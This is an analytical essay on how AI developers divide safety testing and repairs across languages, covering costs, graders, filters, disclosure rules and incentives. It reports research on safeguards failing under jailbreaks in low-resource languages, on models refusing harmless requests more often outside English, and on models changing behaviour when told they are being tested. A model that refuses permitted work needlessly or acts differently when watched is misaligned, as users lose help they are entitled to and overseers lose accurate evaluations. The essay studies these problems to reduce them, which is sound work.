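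Suppose a developer wants to test a model in one language with 2,300 new prompts. Each prompt takes ten minutes to write, and three people each spend three minutes grading every answer. At $18 an hour, the test costs about $13,000. At $54, the top rate for RTP-LX, it costs about $39,000. Testing 50 languages at the lower rate would cost roughly $650,000, not much more than one unit in the worked example. This leaves out managers, long conversations and repairs, and repairs are probably the largest expense. Still, the cost of testing is a poor reason not to find out where a model fails.

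### Experts in both a language and a weapon

Tests for severe misuse need people with both native fluency and weapons or cyber expertise, a scarce combination that the Frontier Model Forum asks for. Few people in the world are likely to be native speakers of Amharic, experts on dangerous pathogens and willing to do this work. Export controls and the risk of leaks shrink the pool further.

Minimum testing requires less of this expertise than a full evaluation. A Burmese speaker with no training in biology can see whether a model has refused a request. The developer needs an expert only when the model does answer, to judge whether the answer would help an attacker, and that expert could work with a native speaker. Such pairs would miss some things that a person with both skills would notice, such as local slang for a chemical, but they would catch a safeguard that failed completely.

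The Forum suggests that government AI safety institutes recruit the experts and provide secure facilities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a precedent, the joint government test in ten languages, though that test covered subjects much less sensitive than weapons. Burmese, Hausa and Amharic are not main languages in any of the nine jurisdictions that took part, so developers would need other partners for some of the languages where they know least.

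### Translated tests and multilingual filters

Translation is the cheapest way to cover more languages. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found that people who corrected good machine translations matched the best quality at 60% of the cost of translating from scratch. Some work by native speakers is still worth paying for. *On the Economics of Multilingual Few-shot Learning* (Ahuja, Choudhury and Dandapat, 2022) modelled the cheapest mix of translated and manually created training data for question answering, and found that it always included some manual data unless translation was free.

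Translated tests are adequate for finding languages where safeguards fail on plain requests, but a good score on one is weak evidence that users are safe. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe questions for one benchmark and altered some unsafe answers. Translations can also miss how people write. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian and Javanese. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time on a Chinese test built around local values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese tests.

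Filters can also translate text before checking it. *Translate, Then Detect* (2025) reports that this improved toxicity detection in 13 of 16 languages. It helped most where the language had plenty of data and the translation was good, so it is least useful for the languages with the greatest need. A developer can instead train one filter on many languages. *CREST* (2025) does this with machine-translated examples, but acknowledges that translation may lose cultural cues.

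Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds moderation systems, tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. They scored each system on how well it ranked hateful statements without slurs or insults above similar-looking harmless text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the other nine languages, Arabic and Hindi aside, the average rose from 0.65 for a small filter to 0.81 for two larger ones. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, neither large filter scored above 0.59, although one was trained on both languages. These filters are designed to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, and may do better at that task. Still, the result shows that a better filter can widen the gap between languages.

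The language of a filter's rules can also affect its scores. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai experiment, tested three filters on the same answers to asylum seekers' questions, with the same policy written in English or Farsi. Glider's scores differed between the two versions by at least two points on a five-point scale in 22 to 32 of every 60 cases, depending on which model had written the answers. FlowJudge's scores almost never changed that much, but they were more lenient than the human reviewer's.

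Specialized training can do better. Azime and colleagues asked models to sort unsafe prompts into ten categories. A model adapted to African languages scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages, which is a small gap, though neither score is high.

### Shared test sets

Developers could also split the cost of tests. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, runs AILuminate, a set of safety benchmarks that any developer can use. It offers tests in English and French, and MLCommons says Chinese and Hindi versions are in development. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes research on further tests for Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, among others. A pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts combines text with images, and native speakers check that each prompt suits the local context.

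Sharing a test lowers the fixed cost of covering a language, so developers that would not pay for a test alone could find the language worth covering. Each developer would still have to pay to fix its own model. A public test becomes less useful if developers train on its questions, so the organisers have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

Shared tests do not automatically follow risk either. The partners in the new research include universities or public bodies in India, South Korea, Japan and Singapore, and these countries closely match the list of languages. For African languages, MLCommons is working with Masakhane, a grassroots research network, to assess which ones are ready for a benchmark. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* lists insufficient coverage by language models and automatic graders as a known obstacle for many of these languages. If MLCommons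 waits for that coverage, the languages that models handle worst will be the last to get a test. Human graders could fill the gap at first, since reading 1,000 answers at three minutes each takes only 50 hours.

### The objection that risk weights are guesses

Multiplying uncertain numbers can make guesswork look precise, and this is a fair objection where a developer can't measure the inputs in advance. Usage is well known, and a developer can measure failure rates on single requests for perhaps $13,000 to $39,000 a language. But it can learn how much a unit of spending lowers the failure rate in Hausa only by trying, and no measurement can settle how many cases of fraud are as bad as one suicide.

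A developer still has to divide its safety budget among languages, and any division gives each language a weight. A developer that spends almost nothing on a language with 15 million users is acting as if harm to those users hardly matters, or as if money could not reduce it. If the developer writes down its weights, others can at least challenge them.

Rough weights are also enough for the largest decisions. In the worked example, weights that were off by a factor of three never justified dividing the budget by revenue. The errors did change the order of the smaller priorities, so a developer should sort languages into broad bands instead of ranking them one by one. Sabadin and colleagues suggest shuffling the results among the languages many times to check whether the real gap is larger than chance would produce. If it isn't, more testing is a better use of money than moving the budget.

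For severe misuse, the objection that risk is hard to estimate by language is a good reason to prefer a minimum safety standard. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that someone will plan a biological attack in Burmese rather than Uzbek, but a developer doesn't need that estimate to set a maximum failure rate for every language in which its model gives useful help.

### The objection that more filtering means more refusals

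Extra safety work can make a model less useful to the people it is supposed to protect. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open-weight models with copies from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They gave both versions harmless requests that sounded dangerous, in English and five other languages, and a model judge chose the more helpful answer. In most of the models, safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English, and in many of those languages it also added less protection. On two of the three sets of requests, outright refusals explained little of the extra loss. The safety-trained models more often gave answers that were less complete or practical.

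Qwen3 was the exception in that its safety training disadvantaged speakers of other languages less than English speakers, but only because the model often failed to engage when speakers of other languages made harmful requests.

Crude filters can do far more damage. Mustafa and Wu describe one type that blocks text that a model scores as statistically unusual, on the theory that attacks are unusual too. It blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. Making models more cautious in general also affects languages unevenly. When Garg and colleagues told models they were in a safety test, refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 percentage points in English.

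A developer can include this cost in its calculation:

net benefit = E × Δf × S − H × Δr × C

H is the number of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Δr is the rise in the share of them the model refuses, and C is the harm done by each wrongful refusal. In the example's large, poor language, halving the failure rate prevents 4,500 harmful answers. Suppose users make 20 harmless sensitive requests for every dangerous one, or 3 million a year. If the refusal rate for harmless requests rises by one point, the model wrongly refuses 30,000 more of them, and the work is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the rate rises by 4.4 points, as in the Indian languages, a harmful answer has to be about 29 times as bad.

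Coaching someone through a suicide attempt easily passes that test, while a mildly insulting joke does not. The objection is therefore a strong argument against making every filter stricter in every language, but a weak one against work on the most serious harms. It is also a reason to pay native speakers to write harmful and harmless examples, which can help a model tell the two apart, rather than just lower the threshold for refusal.

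The developer has to measure both false alarms and missed harm to know which problem it has. The small filter that Sabadin and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 22.7% of harmless text in Hindi written in Latin script, its lowest rate for any language tested, but it missed 72.1% of the implicit hate in that language. A refusal can be a safety failure for someone in a suicidal crisis, so a test of self-harm conversations in Bengali should count abrupt refusals as well as harmful advice.

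## Which disclosure rules and incentives could change the allocation

Few rules require developers to disclose how they divide safety work between languages. The main international agreement on multilingual testing is voluntary and covers performance rather than safety. The European Union's detailed safety code does not cover language, and California requires little more than a list of the languages a model supports.

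### The New Delhi commitments

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in February 2026 and announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments there. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. It does not list xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

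One commitment, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), is for signatories to publish statistics from anonymised usage data by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. The statistics are meant to inform policy on jobs and skills, and the wording does not require figures by language. OpenAI has since published ChatGPT's leading languages, which is the kind of data needed to allocate safety work by risk, but it may have done so for reasons unrelated to the commitment.

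Under the other commitment, signatories will test multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts". They may choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems for these tests. They will also work with local groups on tests for underrepresented languages. A developer could comply by testing one model's general knowledge in a few languages and helping a local group with another test. OpenAI's IndQA, which tests capability, would count. The Indian ministry likewise stresses effectiveness and good user experience in its summary, which appears in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

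The emphasis on performance reflects a change in the summits. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, describes how their focus moved from existential risk in 2023 to adoption and development by 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Brakel complained that delegates discussed child safety and national security urgently in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome. Nolan also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

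So far there is little sign that the commitments have improved safety reporting. Anthropic published less detail by language in September than in February, the month it signed. This does not breach the commitment, which covers capabilities and does not clearly require signatories to publish test results. Anthropic is developing tests for India with the local organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Digital Green works with farmers and Adalat AI with courts, so these tests will probably measure usefulness more than safety.

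The Asia Group expects signatories to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of the G7. According to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three or four hours to complete. Brookings, an American think tank, recommends stronger verification and a clearer idea of who the reports are for. Such a short form can record that a company tested in Hindi, but it is a poor way to find out how thorough the testing was.

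Outside pressure may help before the 2027 summit. *Building Momentum* commits the non-profit Partnership on AI to tracking what companies and governments have done about their summit pledges. But a signatory that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

Accounts of two later voluntary agreements mention no provision on languages. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a September accord on independent audits and internal controls. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes principles announced in December on human control, honesty and the environment. But the White House task force expects developers to have partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and those evaluators could test in several languages if their contracts required it.

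### Binding rules

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They may also do so in other ways, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to begin in August 2026.

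None of the safety chapter's ten commitments requires developers to test or report by language, but regulators could use several of them to push for it. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks. A safeguard that fails whenever an attacker writes in Burmese would probably not meet that standard. Developers must also give the Commission's AI Office all the relevant test results, with at least five random examples from each test and more on request. The office could therefore ask to see a model's answers in Polish, or ask why the developer hadn't tested in that language.

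The Code also comes close to requiring developers to allocate resources according to risk. Management must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money and computing power for the dangers involved. But this covers only systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as weapons attacks.

The disclosure rules cover harm to individual users mainly through incident reports. A developer that learns its model was involved in someone's death has 10 days to report it, and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. The report must eventually cover the victim, the chain of events, the model's answers and the root cause, but it need not state the language of the conversation. Requiring that would add almost no work, and over time it would give regulators a record of actual harm by language, which nobody has now.

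The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Developers have to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a short report before releasing a new frontier model. The report must list the languages the model supports, but the law does not require tests in any of them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a single suicide. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, however many people use them.

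Even a bare list of supported languages is useful. Peppin and colleagues point out that it allows governments to test a model in the languages its developer claims to support, though the developer decides what counts as support.

Other countries have done little to require tests in their own languages. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which also took effect in January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power but does not require separate tests in Korean. India has relied on voluntary frameworks.

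China's rules show that a government can get chatbots tested in its main language without naming that language. A 2024 technical standard for chatbots offered to the Chinese public calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which are bound to be mostly in Chinese given the audience. Models should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set they ought to answer. The standard also enforces political censorship, so it is a poor guide to what to test, but it shows that a large country can make developers test for both harmful answers and over-refusal.

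### Tests run by governments

Governments can also do the testing themselves, as Singapore and its partners did in ten languages. They can then cover languages that a developer hasn't chosen to test, and publish results that the developer might have kept private.

Limited access to models is one obstacle to independent testing. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), four researchers from public-interest groups argue that company policies do little to enable such testing. Some companies give researchers access but choose the evaluators themselves. The four researchers want legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Signatories to the EU code already must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They must also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the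 fewest safeguards.

Money is the other obstacle, since Denmark could easily pay for tests in Danish but Myanmar, Ethiopia and many other countries would find it much harder. If developers left all such testing to governments, unequal public budgets might preserve the gap between the languages of rich and poor countries. International funding could reduce it. At the New Delhi summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a network on trustworthy AI, which could run tests in the languages of countries whose governments can't.

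If a government test shows that a commercial model gives harmful advice in Hausa, only the developer can retrain the model, so the test leads to a fix only if the developer has a reason to act.

### A minimal disclosure table

Peppin and colleagues want developers to report which languages each model supports and how well it performs in them. They also want researchers to check published reports for safety measures in each language, and governments to pay for open test sets, both translated and local. These proposals would reveal much about performance, but they don't specify how much testing a developer should disclose or how anyone should check the grading.

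A short table in each model card could cover both.

| Item | Minimum content | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Languages served | Every language above a set number of users, whether or not the developer advertises it | The data view, since good performance in an untested language would rule out weak ability as the reason |
| Share of use | Share of users by main language | The market view, since it separates languages with many users from languages with rich users |
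| Tests run | Number of different prompts for each type of harm, and the share that native speakers wrote | The severity view, which predicts the widest language coverage for the gravest dangers |
| Results by language | Rates of harmful help and over-refusal, with margins of error | The market view, since later cards would show whether developers fix profitable languages sooner |
| Grader checks | Agreement between the model judge and native speakers | The data view, since it shows where judges are unreliable and whether the developer could find reviewers |

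If such a table showed that Bengali had ten times as many users as Danish, but that the developer had tested Danish with 2,000 native prompts and Bengali with 200 translated ones, that would be good evidence for the market view. The two languages have similar amounts of text, so the amount of text would not explain the difference. More thorough testing in Bengali than in Danish would count against the market view. The table would still lack revenue by language, but outsiders could estimate it roughly from each language's share of use and its speakers' incomes.

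The grader check is cheap if reviewers focus on the answers the grader accepted. Suppose a model used as a grader marks 40 of 4,000 Hindi answers as harmful, a failure rate of 1%. Native speakers then reread 500 of the 3,960 answers it accepted and find five harmful ones. That implies the grader missed about 40 in total, so the true rate is nearer 2%. At three minutes an answer and $18 an hour, the check costs $450. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that the grader's figure is too low.

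The threshold for including a language should be a number of users instead of a percentage. For a product with 800 million users, a 1% threshold would exempt any language with fewer than 8 million. It could leave out Burmese, which at least a million people use as their main language on ChatGPT.

### How much pressure it would take

Disclosure costs a developer little, so its effect depends on who reacts to it. In the earlier made-up example, a developer could spend $500,000 to prevent 500 serious harms a year in the language of a poor country, but that would let it keep only $100,000 in profit. Any incentive has to cover the remaining $400,000.

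| Mechanism | What would close the gap |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Bad press that would otherwise cost $400,000 a year in profit |
| Liability | Full compensation of $20,000 each for 20 of the 500 victims |
| Public procurement | A government contract worth $400,000 a year in profit, conditional on the safety work |
| Public funding | A grant for 80% of the cost |
| Market access | A 4% yearly chance of losing the country's entire $10 million in profit |

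These sums are small for a large company or a rich government, but poor countries can rarely apply such pressure.

The best evidence that public disclosure can work comes from face-analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates, broken down by sex and skin colour, for three companies' programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft. At Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, the error rates for this group were 31.4% and 22.5%.

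Five companies are too few to prove that the audit caused the improvement, and the three named companies may have been working on the problem already. Still, the case resembles safety across languages because good average scores had hidden poor results for one group until separate figures exposed them. The main difference is that the American press covered the audit heavily. A table showing poor results in Hausa might get little attention unless journalists or customers in larger markets took it up.

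Evidence from AI reporting itself is much weaker. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that companies in the Hiroshima process found reporting useful internally. These companies had volunteered and were assessing their own experience, and a company can find reporting useful without making its models safer.

**Liability.** In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company launched parental controls for ChatGPT the next month. Publicity probably mattered as much as the lawsuit, though their effects are hard to separate. A safeguard introduced after an English-language case can help families elsewhere, but alerts about a teenager's distress are useful for one who writes in Hindi only if the system recognises distress in Hindi.

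The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will extend liability to more users in Europe by treating software as a product and covering medically recognised psychological harm. This should give developers a stronger reason to test in languages such as Danish and Polish. The directive does nothing for someone harmed in Ethiopia, so it could widen the gap in testing between European languages and Amharic.

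In the CEPA article, Schlaepfer suggests that governments use public contracts to require investment in multilingual capacity. This could work well in India, where the government is a large potential customer. But a contract that requires only capacity would have the same weakness as the New Delhi commitments, because a company could satisfy it by making its model more fluent. Governments should also require results on harmful answers and over-refusal in each language their staff and citizens will use.

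**Public funding.** A free test set would cover less than a tenth of the $500,000 in the example, since most of the cost is repairs. Governments would help more by also funding training examples that any developer could use, especially on subjects such as suicide, where native-language data barely exist. Schlaepfer proposes opening up material from archives and public broadcasters. This should help models write better Hausa, but the material contains few conversations with people in crisis.

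He also thinks it is unrealistic to demand large investments in thousands of languages, and wants governments to set criteria for choosing the languages where investment would benefit the most people. For safety, those criteria should include failure rates as well as numbers of speakers. Otherwise the money may go to widely spoken languages whose speakers developers already protect fairly well.

Making market access conditional on safety work is the strongest lever for a country with a valuable market, because the developer risks losing all its profit there. It does not work for a very small language. If 200,000 people use a model in a language and each brings in $1 a year, the developer would lose $200,000 by leaving but spend $500,000 on the required safety work by staying.

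### How a disclosure duty could go wrong

Developers could meet the duty by translating one English test into 50 languages, having a model grade the answers and publishing 50 reassuring scores. Bhatia and colleagues fear that the New Delhi commitments will become this sort of box-ticking. For example, they say a health test translated from English might omit the questions Indian users have about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in the West. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project avoided this problem in Samiksha, a set of tests they built with Indian community health workers, who told them which terms people use and how long people like answers to be.

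The proposed table would make it easier to spot testing done only to meet the requirement, because it would show how many prompts native speakers wrote and whether they agreed with the judge. Developers could also separate harms that people recognise everywhere from those tied to a particular place. Peppin and colleagues describe a red-teaming set in eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, in which paid native speakers labelled each prompt "global" or "local". A model that did well on global prompts and badly on local ones would probably have learned its safety behaviour from English data.

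Publishing each language's results on weapons and cyberattacks could also help attackers, so those results should stay out of the public table. The EU code offers a reasonable compromise, under which developers give the AI Office full reports and can cut sensitive details from public versions. They can also delay publishing an outside evaluator's findings by up to 30 business days, or longer if publication would materially increase the risk. Results on over-refusal and self-harm don't need this delay.

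Small developers can fairly object to the cost. Testing ten languages at $13,000 each would cost $130,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be a large expense for a start-up. But a threshold based on user numbers would exempt most start-ups in most languages, and the EU code already lets smaller firms submit less detailed reports. Repairs can also cost less than the $500,000 in the example. Cohere trained its Aya model to copy a safer model's responses to harmful requests, which cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78–89%, as judged by human experts. Peppin and colleagues, who work for Cohere, call the method relatively straightforward.

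The most serious danger of disclosure is that developers will stop supporting languages in which their results are poor. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, hospitals and surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients ended up worse off. A developer could similarly improve its average by dropping a language such as Amharic.

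A developer might drop a language from its supported list without making the model any less able to write it. Mistral officially supports only a handful of languages, but Peppin and colleagues note that many people rely on its models in others. A rule based on supported languages, like California's, gives developers a reason to keep the list short, while one based on actual use would still cover those people. The duty could also be lighter for smaller languages, perhaps a test of 100 prompts and a clear warning to users if the model does badly. With so little testing required, few developers would save much by blocking a language, and its speakers would at least know when not to trust the answers.
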